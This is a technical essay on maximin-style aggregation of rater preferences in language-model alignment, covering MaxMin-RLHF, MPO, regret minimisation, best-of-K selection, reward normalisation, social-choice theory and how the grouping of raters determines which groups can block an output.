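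They also trained Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, using the same number of comparisons for each criterion. Each criterion can stand for a group of raters who care only about that quality. At a β of 0.1, a weak KL penalty, the humorous policy got a weight close to zero despite its equal share of the data. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmless policy already scoring well for humour. Raters who wanted humour would therefore have had almost no influence on the model.

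Wang and colleagues also used a stronger penalty of 0.5 and left out one criterion at a time. The next table gives the resulting rewards in standard deviations, with the reference policy at zero.

| Criteria in training | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Without helpful | −0.11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Without harmless | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
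| Without humorous | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.10 |

In the table, every criterion's reward fell below the reference policy's when training ignored that criterion. Including helpfulness raised its own reward by 0.16 but lowered each of the other two by 0.10. Including humour lowered helpfulness by 0.13 but raised harmlessness by 0.14. These differences are small and have no error margins, so they are more reliable evidence of the kind of trade-off maximin makes than of its size.

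Wang and colleagues shift each criterion's rewards before comparing them, and a different shift could produce different weights.

### The reference policy as the fallback

A political veto usually leaves the status quo in place. In maximin training, the closest equivalent to the status quo is the reference policy, because the KL penalty penalises moving away from it. Suppose the reference policy gives A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each, and the two groups have the same rewards as at the start. The table shows the maximin policy for different penalties.

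| KL penalty β | Minority's weight | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | – | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

At a β of 1, the minority has all the weight, yet the model still gives A in four responses out of five. As the penalty weakens, the minority's weight falls, but A almost disappears. A group can therefore have a large weight and little effect on the model. How fully a group can block a response depends on how far the developer lets training move the policy.

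Son and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the weights after trying five penalties on prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Weaker penalties concentrated the weight on harmlessness, the lower of the two rewards, while stronger ones left the weights more equal. This is probably because their algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a fixed number of steps, which get smaller as the penalty gets stronger. In the exact solution, a very strong penalty gives all the weight to whichever group is worst off under the reference policy, because the policy can't move far enough for another group to become worst off.

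At the true optimum, the lowest reward is never below the lowest reward under the reference policy, because training could always leave the policy unchanged and incur no penalty. But a group that starts well above that minimum can lose a lot. At a β of 0.1, the majority's reward falls from 0.93 under the reference policy to 0.52, while the minority's rises from 0.08 to 0.52. The majority could block this change under a rule that required every group's consent, but it can't under maximin.

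### Losing on one topic and gaining on another

In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues average each group's reward over all prompts before comparing groups, so a group can do badly on one topic if it does well enough on another. Suppose half the prompts are about politics and half are about cooking, and the model has two possible responses to each.

| Topic | Response | Majority | Minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
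| Politics | A | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Politics | C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cooking | D | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Cooking | E | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With rewards averaged over prompts and no KL penalty, maximin picks A for politics and D for cooking, which gives both groups an average of 0.7. The minority gets nothing from A but doesn't block it, because D makes up for the loss. Maximin applied to each prompt separately would pick C and E, and both groups would average only 0.6. A veto on every topic can leave everyone worse off because it prevents trades between topics that benefit both groups.

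Whether such an exchange is acceptable depends on what the minority loses. Raters may well accept a blander recipe in return for a better answer about politics, but a good recipe hardly makes up for a response that insults their religion. Averaging also gives a minority little protection on rare topics. If politics made up 1 per cent of the prompts, switching from C to A would lower the minority's average reward by only 0.006, which a tiny improvement elsewhere would offset. The choice of training prompts therefore affects which responses a group can block.

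The same distinction applies to the weights. MaxMin-RLHF and MPO look for a single set of weights for all prompts. For comparison, Son and colleagues built a training method that chooses a criterion separately for each prompt. It samples several responses, averages their scores on each criterion, and trains on the criterion with the lowest average. A criterion with high scores on most prompts can still determine what the model learns from the few where it has the lowest average of all the criteria.

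### Picking the response with the best lowest score

Even when the developer takes a separate minimum for each prompt, a policy can compensate a group by varying its responses to that prompt. This is why a coin toss between A and B beats C when C is worth only 0.4 to both groups. If the developer instead takes the minimum for each response, that compensation is lost. A and B then each score 0 and C scores 0.4, so C wins and the minority blocks A completely.

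Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, proposed a method that works like this. It leaves the language model untrained and selects among its responses:

1. Draw K responses to the prompt from the model.
2. Score each response with every reward model.
3. Note the lowest score of each response.
4. Return the response whose lowest score is highest.

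Suppose two reward models give four responses the scores (10, 2), (6, 5), (4, 8) and (7, 4). The lowest scores are 2, 5, 4 and 4, so the method returns the second response. The first has a higher average than the second, but its score of 2 rules it out.

Yoon and colleagues apply the method to criteria such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness, because a developer seldom knows how much each user cares about each one. If a user's satisfaction is a weighted average of the scores on these criteria, it can't be lower than the lowest score. Raising the lowest score therefore raises the minimum satisfaction guaranteed to every user, whatever their weights.

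This method comes closer to a true veto than MaxMin-RLHF does, because one very low score rules out a response whenever a less divisive one is available. But it can choose only among responses drawn from the original model. If that model gives A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each, C appears among four draws only 19 per cent of the time. Without C, A and B tie at zero, and with random tie-breaking the method returns A in about 77 per cent of all cases. With 100 draws, C appears 99 per cent of the time. Increasing K, the number of draws, therefore strengthens the veto, much as weakening the KL penalty does in training.

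Son and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, tested this kind of selection on 1,024 prompts with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Two reward models scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o then rated the selected response and an ordinary response from the same model on both qualities. The selected response won if its lower rating was higher than the ordinary response's lower rating. The table gives the percentage of wins.

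| How the response was chosen | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest lowest score | 53.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 52.6 |
| Highest average score | 54.2 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Harmlessness score only | 52.3 | 52.7 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Helpfulness score only | 54.9 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.5 |

Choosing by the lowest score did worse than choosing by the average at every K, even though the test rewarded a high minimum. Most of the gaps are small compared with each figure's standard error of about 1.6 points, but the 4.4-point gap at 16 draws is harder to attribute to chance. Choosing by helpfulness alone did best.

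Son and colleagues blame the harmlessness reward model. A reward model only approximates what raters want, and searching through more responses finds more that it wrongly scores highly. The lowest-score rule is especially vulnerable to this because the reward model that usually gives the lowest score determines most of the choices. A close variant of the rule did raise the minimum of the reward models' scores, which reached 0.80 with 16 draws, against 0.71 for equal weights, but GPT-4o's evaluation showed no matching improvement in the responses. If the same thing happened with rater groups, errors in one group's reward model could block responses that the group itself did not object to.

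Son and colleagues' main method applies maximin within a single response. It draws 16 continuations, each a block of 16 tokens (words or parts of words), and predicts how well each will turn out on every criterion. It then calculates new weights for the criteria, adds the best continuation to the response and starts again. In one response, most of the weight went to truthfulness in the first two blocks, and some of it moved to safety in the last two. This method won 59.1 per cent of the comparisons, against 57.6 per cent for the same procedure with equal weights, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

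Taking the minimum separately for each response can give a veto to even a single person. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes methods for writing one statement on behalf of people who disagree about a public issue. The methods represent each participant with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. The less probable a statement is under that model, the higher its perplexity. A statement's score is its highest perplexity for any participant, and one method samples four statements and keeps the one with the lowest score. A statement that suits everyone else can therefore be rejected because of its perplexity for one participant, even though the method doesn't use that participant's actual view of the statement.

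## Who counts as worst off when groups' rewards share no common scale?

Maximin compares rewards across groups, but raters never make that comparison. Their choices determine only the differences between rewards within a group, so a developer can add any constant to all of a group's rewards without changing the predicted probability of any choice. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. Developers can't infer the constant from choice data, but under maximin it can determine which response the model gives.

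The majority and minority again disagree about responses A, B and C, and there is again no KL penalty. The majority's rewards stay at 1, 0 and 0.6. The minority's start at 0, 1 and 0.6, and the table shows what happens when the developer adds a constant to all three of the minority's rewards.

| Constant added | Minority's rewards for A, B, C | Maximin policy | Reward of each group | Minority's weight |
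| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −1, 0, −0.4 | always B | 0 | 0.6 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0.1 | half B, half C | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0, 1, 0.6 | always C | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.1 | half A, half C | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| +1 | 1, 2, 1.6 | always A | 1 | 0 to 0.4 |

In every row the minority chooses B over A 73 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time, but its power ranges from getting its favourite response every time to blocking nothing. In the second row, a policy that produces B with probability b and C otherwise gives the majority a reward of 0.6(1 − b) and the minority b + 0.6(1 − b) − 0.5. The two are equal when b is 0.5. Constants below −1 or above +1 have no further effect, because one group's best reward is then below the other's worst.

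Averaging doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one group's rewards changes every policy's score by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies the same. This holds for any weighted average with fixed weights. Under maximin, the weights depend on the constant, as the last column shows.

A reward model's constant can depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers with which training began. Some researchers, such as Zhong and colleagues, fix it by assumption. They define each group's reward as a weighted sum of the response's features plus a number C₀, which is the same for every group. They note that C₀ cancels out of every comparison but can still change which policy is best. A shared constant can't change which policy maximin picks, but it can change which one the Nash product picks. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 10 and 1, and another gives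 both groups 4. The products are 10 and 16, so the second policy wins. If C₀ rises by 10, the products become 220 and 196, and the first wins. Maximin only needs the groups to have no separate constants, which assumes that a response whose features were all zero would be worth the same to everyone.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, assume instead that there is an "outside option" worth zero to every rater. They want to rank responses by average value, and the choice of outside option does not affect that ranking. It would matter a great deal under maximin, because in the example the maximin policy is always whichever of A, B or C is worth zero to both groups. A developer who picked a refusal to answer as the common zero would be assuming that a refusal leaves every group equally well off.

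### Decisive choices stretch a group's rewards

Groups' rewards can also differ in scale. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + exp(−κ(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u is how much a rater values a response, and κ is how closely the rater's choices follow those values. Fitting a reward model recovers only the product κu, plus an unknown constant. A group that cares twice as much therefore produces the same data as a group that chooses twice as consistently. Gölz and colleagues give all users the same κ and restrict u to between 0 and 1. These assumptions are reasonable for a theorem but hard to check in real raters. Careful raters may choose more consistently than hurried ones who care just as much. A group whose members disagree can look indifferent, because their opposite choices cancel.

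Suppose both groups' least-liked responses stay at zero, but the minority's rewards shrink to a hundredth of their size, so that A, B and C are worth 0, 0.01 and 0.006 to it. The minority now chooses B over A barely more than half the time, but the maximin policy still gives B 98 per cent of the time. The minority's reward is close to zero under any policy, so it is nearly always the lower of the two, and maximin favours policies that raise it even slightly. If the minority were indifferent, its reward would be zero under every policy, and maximin would rank all policies equally.

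Pooled training also favours weak preferences, though to a lesser degree. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the differences between responses' features are normally distributed, a pooled reward model weights each rater's preferences by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the rater chooses the first response of a pair. This product is 0.25 for a rater who chooses at random and about 0.01 for one who picks the same response 99 times in 100.

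### Putting every group's zero in the same place

Wang and colleagues explain that maximin needs some normalisation because, if one group's rewards are below another's for every response, the policy depends largely on the lower group and neglects the other. They mention two common remedies and propose their own.

The simplest fix is to subtract each group's lowest reward, so that its worst response is worth zero. This removes any constant added to a group's rewards, but it assumes that every group's worst response is equally bad. It also makes the result depend on responses the model would never give. If the example also includes a response D, to which the majority gives 0 and the minority −1, subtracting the minimum adds 1 to all the minority's rewards. The maximin policy then changes from always C to always A, even though nobody wants D. The minority can no longer block A because it dislikes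 D even more. For a language model, the worst response may be a string of gibberish that no rater has ever seen, and a reward model's scores are least reliable for such responses.

Another remedy is to convert rewards to Z-scores by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences in scale as well as constants. The nearly indifferent minority would get the same Z-scores as the original one, and so the same influence. That corrects for carelessness if the minority's choices were close to random because its raters were careless. But if they really didn't mind, it makes a trivial preference count as a strong one and magnifies any errors in the reward model.

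The mean also depends on which responses the developer scores. Suppose they come from a reference policy that gives A 90 per cent of the time and B and C 5 per cent each. The majority's mean reward is then 0.93 and the minority's is 0.08, but Z-scoring sets both means to zero. Maximin on the Z-scores gives A 85 per cent of the time and C 15 per cent, whereas maximin on the original rewards always gives C. With Z-scores, a group counts as badly off only if it does worse than under the reference policy, so the minority's low mean reward under that policy no longer matters.

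The normalisation in MPO is less transparent. Wang and colleagues took it from earlier work on training without a separate reward model, and it replaces each reward r(x, y) with

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log E₀[exp(r(x, y′) / β)]

E₀ is the average over responses y′ drawn from the reference policy. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards adds 5 to both terms, so the constant cancels. Because the operator works on each prompt separately, it also removes constants that vary between prompts. Wang and colleagues prove that applying it a second time changes nothing, and that one group's normalised rewards can't all be lower than every one of another's. This rules out the extreme case that worried them, but two groups' scales can overlap and still not be comparable.

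The subtracted term has a concrete meaning. It is the highest value of reward minus KL penalty that the group could get from a policy made for it alone. MPO therefore measures how far each group falls short of its own best result. Since r̃(x, y) equals β times the logarithm of πᵢ(y | x) / π₀(y | x), where πᵢ is group i's own policy, the shortfall works out as

β · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Maximin on the normalised rewards thus picks the policy that minimises the largest divergence from any group's own policy. This assumes that every group would be equally well off under its own policy.

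The penalty β affects where the zero lies. The subtracted term is close to the reward of the group's favourite response when β is very small, and to the group's average reward under the reference policy when β is very large. With a very large β, maximin therefore gives little extra weight to a group that the reference policy serves badly. With the same reference policy as before and a β of 1, maximin gives A 80 per cent of the time on the original rewards and 89 per cent after MPO's normalisation. At a β of 0.1 the figures are 38 and 53 per cent. In this example MPO's normalisation weakens the minority's veto, although it doesn't change the minority's choices.

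### Minimising the largest regret

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) replaces the lowest reward with the largest regret. A group's regret is the reward its own policy would give it minus the reward it gets, before the KL penalty, with negative values counted as zero. The objective is to minimise the largest regret plus the KL penalty. Adding a constant to a group's rewards changes both rewards equally, so the constant cancels. In the example without a KL penalty, always giving C leaves each group with a regret of 0.4 and remains the best policy in every row of the first table.

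Regret reverses the effect of differences in scale but doesn't remove the differences. The next table shows the results of multiplying the minority's rewards by different amounts. The middle column gives the results under maximin with each group's lowest reward set to zero.

| Minority's rewards multiplied by | Maximin, lowest reward at zero | Smallest largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.5% A, 62.5% C | 29% B, 71% C |
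| 1 | always C | always C |
| 1/2 | 37.5% B, 62.5% C | 29% A, 71% C |
| 1/100 | 98% B, 2% C | 98% A, 2% C |

If rewards are measured from each group's worst response, a group with small rewards looks deprived whichever response is chosen, and the nearly indifferent minority gets its way 98 per cent of the time. That minority almost never gets its way under regret, which measures each group's loss from its favourite response, because it never has much to lose. Regret gives the more sensible answer here if small rewards mean weak preferences, but it also gives more influence to a group that chooses decisively for reasons other than strong preference.

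Responses that the model won't give cause a problem for regret too. Suppose the original example had another response, E, worth 2 to the minority and −10 to the majority. E is far too bad for the majority to be part of the best policy, but it raises the minority's best possible reward from 1 to 2. This adds 1 to the minority's regret for every other response, and the best policy changes from always C to always B. A group can therefore gain from having a favourite that nobody else could accept. Regret also gives no special priority to a group that would be badly served even by a policy made for it alone.

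Chidambaram and colleagues don't fit separate reward models. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on raters' choices directly, and recover each group's rewards from its trained policy. A version of expectation-maximisation gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group, and each group's policy trains on choices weighted by those probabilities. To combine the groups, their method:

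1. Starts from the reference policy with equal group weights.
2. Trains the policy on a few batches of choices, using the current weights.
3. Estimates each group's regret.
4. Gives more weight to groups with larger regret, and repeats from step 2.

With a learning rate of 1, a group with a regret of 2 gets about 2.7 times the weight of a group with a regret of 1. This weighting is an approximation that takes less memory and computation than solving the full problem, which would require keeping every group's policy in memory and constantly generating new responses.

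They tested the method on simulated raters whose answers followed survey data from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The method's largest regret for any group was 1.73, against 3.18 for a policy trained on all the choices together and 3.54 for an equal mixture of the groups' policies. Mexico had the largest regret although it made up 30 per cent of the raters, twice Britain's share. On a second dataset, built from invented personality types, the method's largest regret was 3.44, against 4.14 for pooled training and 6.26 for the equal mixture.

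These results show that the method reduces the regret it targets, but not that regret is a better target than the lowest reward, because Chidambaram and colleagues didn't train a maximin policy for comparison. In the survey experiment, three of the four countries had zero regret, which means that the shared policy scored at least as well for them as their own policies did. Either the countries' preferences conflicted little, or their own policies were far from the best possible, which would make the measured regret too low.

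### Does indecision identify the worst-off group?

Mukherjee and colleagues based their estimate of how much data maximin needs on Lemma 4.1, under which the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. This is the group with the weakest preferences, which leave its ideal policy spread over many responses. The lemma needs a normalisation to rule out arbitrary constants, but its statement doesn't include one.

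The proof depends on two steps that don't hold in general. Let νᵤ be group u's ideal policy. The group's reward minus the KL penalty equals

β · log E₀[exp(rᵤ / β)] − β · KL(π ‖ νᵤ)

Mukherjee and colleagues drop the first term, although it differs between groups. Dropping it would be valid after MPO's normalisation, which makes the term zero for every group. The worst-off group would then be the one whose ideal policy is furthest from π, and so has the highest value of −E[log νᵤ(y | x)] for responses y drawn from π.

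The proof then treats that quantity as the entropy of νᵤ, although the quantity averages over responses drawn from π and the entropy averages over responses drawn from νᵤ. The two averages can differ whenever the shared policy π isn't the group's own policy νᵤ, and normalisation can't remove the difference.

A small example shows the error. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 1. Group 1 gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, group 2 does the reverse, and group 3 is indifferent. After MPO's normalisation, groups 1 and 2 each give their favourite 0.38 and the other response −0.62, while group 3 gives both 0. By symmetry, the maximin policy gives A and B equally often. Groups 1 and 2 each average −0.12 and are the worst off. Group 3 gets its ideal policy, but that policy has the highest entropy, so under the lemma group 3 would count as the worst off.

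Mukherjee and colleagues' training algorithm picks the group with the lowest estimated reward and never calculates entropy, so their experimental results don't depend on the lemma. But without further assumptions, the difference in entropy doesn't measure how hard the worst-off group is to find.

### What maximin needs to know about welfare

Economists have studied the same problem since 1970, when Amartya Sen introduced the social welfare functional, a rule that takes a number for each person's welfare under each alternative and returns a ranking of the alternatives. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002), d'Aspremont and Gevers classify such rules by which changes to the numbers must leave the ranking unchanged.

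If people's welfare can't be compared at all, the ranking of outcomes must stay the same even when each person's numbers are transformed by a different increasing function. Maximin fails this test because adding a constant to one person's numbers can change whose number is lowest, and so change the ranking. If welfare levels are comparable, the ranking must stay the same only when everyone's numbers are transformed by the same increasing function. Maximin passes this test because such a function keeps all the numbers in the same order.

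This holds for a fixed list of alternatives with known rewards. Training a policy requires more, because a policy's reward is an average over responses. Squaring every reward in the original example preserves all comparisons of levels between groups, but it lowers C from 0.6 to 0.36 for both. A coin toss between A and B, which gives each group an average of 0.5, then beats C. For maximin training, differences between rewards must therefore be meaningful, and levels must be comparable across groups.

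Bradley-Terry rewards supply differences but no levels. If a developer trusts that a difference of 1 means the same for every group, the groups' gains and losses are comparable even though their levels aren't. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, reports a result of d'Aspremont and Gevers for this case: a rule that may compare people's gains but not their levels, and that satisfies several other reasonable conditions, must rank alternatives by the sum of welfare. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for utilities that can all be expressed in a common unit. It shows that a planner who meets the conditions of Arrow's voting theory then maximises their sum. On this evidence, the information in raters' choices fits averaging better than maximin.

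The opposite case, in which levels are comparable but gains aren't, leads to maximin and its relatives. Gevers (1979), in *On Interpersonal Comparability and Social Welfare Orderings*, characterised the rankings that meet three conditions:

- Strong Pareto: an alternative ranks higher if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.
- Anonymity: the ranking stays the same if people exchange their welfare numbers.
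- Level comparability: the ranking stays the same if everyone's numbers go through the same increasing transformation.

Every such ranking is a rank dictatorship, meaning that at some position in the order from worst off to best off, the alternative with the higher number always wins, whatever the numbers at other positions. Kevin Roberts published a closely related result in 1980. These results assume that only the welfare numbers matter. Hammond (1996), in *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem*, credits the theorem behind this assumption to d'Aspremont and Gevers and to Sen, both in 1977. It applies when there are at least three alternatives and the rule accepts every possible set of welfare numbers, ranks two alternatives by their own numbers alone, and ranks them equally if they give everyone the same welfare.

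Leximin meets all three conditions and makes the lowest position decisive. Maximin doesn't quite satisfy strong Pareto, because it leaves ties unbroken. Gevers's three conditions don't favour the lowest position over the highest, so choosing the lowest takes a further judgement about fairness. Among the four policies compared at the start, a rule that made the middle position decisive would pick Q, and one that made the highest decisive would pick P.

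The worst-off group's veto therefore has a deeper cause than the maximin formula. A rule that treats groups alike and can't compare the sizes of their gains and losses has to let one position, such as worst off, override all the others. A developer must be able to compare those sizes to let a large gain for one group outweigh a small loss for another.

D'Aspremont and Gevers write that an observer must choose numbers that make people's welfare comparable before anyone can apply such a rule, and that reasonable observers may disagree about that choice. The theory shows which judgements are consistent with one another, but not which numbers to choose. Subtracting a minimum, using Z-scores and measuring regret are all ways to choose them, and more data on which of two responses raters prefer would not show which way is right.

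## How does the grouping of raters decide who can block an output?

Maximin compares the average rewards of groups, so someone must first decide how to group the raters. Even if all rewards were on a common scale, moving raters between groups could change the policy without any rater changing their mind.

### One set of raters, several policies

In the running example, 95 per cent of raters give A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6, and the other 5 per cent give them 0, 1 and 0.6. If these are the two groups and there is no KL penalty, maximin always picks C.

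Suppose the developer sorts the same people into two equal halves. The first half contains the whole minority and enough majority-type raters to outnumber it nine to one. The average rewards in this half are 0.9 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. The second half contains only majority-type raters. Both halves like A best, so maximin always picks A, and the minority gets nothing.

The minority loses its veto abruptly as its share of its group shrinks. If that share is s, the group's average rewards for A, B and C are 1 − s, s and 0.6, so the group prefers C to A only when s is above 0.4. Maximin always picks C when s is above 0.4, just as if the minority had a group to itself, and always picks A when s is below 0.4. A developer can therefore end the veto just by merging the minority with majority-type raters who make up slightly more than 7.5 per cent of all raters.

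Splitting groups can change the policy too. Suppose that 1 per cent of all raters are counted in the majority but give A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 0. They want B, as the minority does, but get nothing from the compromise, C. While they are in the majority group, they shift its average rewards by only about 0.01, and maximin still picks C more than 99 per cent of the time. If they are given their own group, the best policy becomes half A and half B. When the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the new group gets b and the majority gets a + 0.6c. These add up to at most 1, so at least one of the two groups must get 0.5 or less, and half A and half B gives both of them 0.5.

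| How the developer groups the raters | Policy | Majority-type raters get | Minority gets | The 1 per cent get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone together | always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two mixed halves | always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority and minority | almost always C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Majority, minority and the 1 per cent | half A, half B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last split makes 99 per cent of the raters worse off. It also brings back A, which the minority had blocked.

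Splitting a group can never raise the lowest reward that maximin achieves. A group's reward is the average of its subgroups' rewards, weighted by size, so at least one subgroup gets no more than the whole group does. Dividing raters into smaller groups therefore gives more people the power to block outputs, but the reward each group can insist on stays the same or falls.

### How many groups, and how small?

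MaxMin-RLHF lets the developer choose the number of groups and sets no minimum group size. Chidambaram and colleagues also treat the number of groups as a setting to tune, but they concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, which separate groups only approximate.

Gopinadh and colleagues used the silhouette score to compare clusterings with two to six clusters, and chose three. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when raters lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one. It was only 0.199 for three clusters, even though the simulated raters did belong to three groups. With real raters, such a low score would give a developer little reason to trust the chosen number of clusters.

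Maximin ignores group size, but size affects the clustering that produces the groups. Suppose that on one question 60 per cent of raters pick A over B nine times in ten, 35 per cent pick it six times in ten, and 5 per cent pick it one time in ten. If the developer asks for two groups, the best-fitting division puts the 60 per cent in one group and everyone else in the other. The second group picks A 54 per cent of the time, so its reward model scores A slightly above B, and neither group objects to A. With three groups, the 5 per cent would have their own reward model, which would score B about 2.2 above A. A small group may therefore be merged with a larger one because separating two larger sets of raters improves the fit more.

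Under maximin, splitting a large group into identical smaller ones doesn't give it more power. If the developer split the 95 per cent majority into nineteen such groups, their lowest reward would stay the same, and maximin would still pick C. Under an average that counts every group equally, the nineteen groups would outvote the minority.

At the extreme, each rater is a separate group. No rater's objection is then averaged away, but the reward that maximin can guarantee everyone may be very small. Suppose each rater gives a different response a reward of 1 and all other responses 0. With ten raters, maximin produces each rater's favourite a tenth of the time, so everyone gets an expected reward of 0.1. With a thousand raters, that falls to 0.001.

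More groups also mean more chances for error. Suppose all groups have the same true reward, but the estimate of each group's reward has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest estimate will on average be 0.11 too low with two groups, 0.31 with ten and 0.50 with a hundred. The method would then train the policy for whichever group's reward was most underestimated.

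A minimum group size limits this problem, since a reward model fitted to 25 like-minded raters has errors about a fifth as large as one fitted to a single rater. It can also remove a veto, depending on which raters the developer adds to reach the minimum. Suppose the developer adds majority-type raters to the 5 per cent minority. With a minimum of 10 per cent, the minority would make up half of its group and keep its veto. With a minimum of 15 per cent, it would make up only a third, and maximin would pick A.

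### Who took part, and what they compared

Under averaging, a group's influence grows gradually as the developer recruits more of its members. Under maximin, people the developer hasn't recruited can't block an output, but a group's influence can go from none to a full veto once the developer has recruited enough members to form it. Recruiting more members after that only improves the estimates.

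Even broad recruitment leaves some groups underrepresented. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents ratings of language-model responses by 1,500 people from 75 countries, but the sample skews young, white and educated. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied how 252 raters in the United States and India judged the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Only ten of the raters identified as Indigenous.

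Quality checks can shrink the pool further. Homan and colleagues removed 31 raters as unreliable. One warning sign was unusually frequent disagreement with the other raters, but they reviewed each flagged rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. An automatic filter based on disagreement could remove the people a maximin method is meant to find.

The responses that raters compare matter as much. Suppose a user writes about a bereavement, and some raters prefer a religious reply while others prefer a secular one. If both replies are secular, the two kinds of rater will probably choose alike, and no clustering method can separate them.

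In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models for four responses to each of a set of everyday prompts. On average, only 15 per cent of the sets of four responses contained one that reflected traditional values, and 30 per cent contained one that emphasised economic and physical security over self-expression. Ordinary sampling keeps traditionally minded raters from forming a group of their own because it rarely gives them a response they would choose differently from other raters. When the researchers told a single model to write four responses with diverse values, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

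### Do demographic traits predict preferences?

A developer can group raters by known traits, such as gender or nationality, or by how similar their choices are. Trait groups are easy to name, and their members can complain if the model serves them badly. But grouping by a trait gives people a veto only if the trait correlates with a preference. In the running example, a trait group blocks A only if more than 40 per cent of its members share the minority's rewards.

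Some rater traits are associated with large differences in judgment. In one conversation described by Homan and colleagues, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent judged the reply unsafe, as did 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. Grouping by race would give Black raters a reward model that reflects this objection, but it would also place about nine White raters who shared the objection in a group that mostly did not. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

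In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues looked for such differences across a larger set of responses. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities. Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in the rating itself.

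Ali and colleagues report results for four rater traits and five response qualities. Only seven of the twenty combinations showed a significant effect, and no trait predicted judgements of all five qualities. Gender predicted judgements of toxicity and stereotyping but not of helpfulness, while age predicted only helpfulness. A developer who grouped raters by gender would therefore give women some power over toxic responses, but would mix the age groups that disagreed about helpfulness.

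People with the same trait also disagreed with each other a good deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.44 among Black participants, 0.39 among liberals, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.35 among White participants and 0.33 among conservatives. A trait can noticeably shift a group's average and still be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

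Grouping raters by nationality has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each, including a pair that reflected opposite values. The survey classified people's values as traditional or secular, and as favouring security or self-expression. Many people in every country favoured each of the four possible combinations. A veto for each country would protect the average preferences of its people, but could leave people in all four groups who differ from that average unprotected.

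In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing people's traits helps a model please them. They brought back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. Each participant talked to several versions of the Llama language model without knowing which was which, and rated the conversations from 0 to 100. Versions given a description of the participant's age, gender, employment and similar traits averaged 52. Versions also given a summary of the person's stated wishes and earlier choices averaged 59, and a version fine-tuned on each person's ratings averaged 65. Part of this gap is due to length, because participants liked longer responses and the versions that relied on descriptions wrote shorter ones.

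Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to play each participant, based on the person's traits and their own description of their values and how an AI should behave. After reading the four conversations, GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8 per cent of the time. So even with a detailed profile, GPT-4o predicted less than half of the predictable part of people's choices.

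*Beyond Demographics* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about models trained to predict how individuals perceive texts. The models learned a known person's judgements reasonably well from examples, but they couldn't generalise patterns between traits and judgements to new people. Knowing who had made a judgement usually improved predictions more than knowing that person's traits, although an earlier study had found the opposite.

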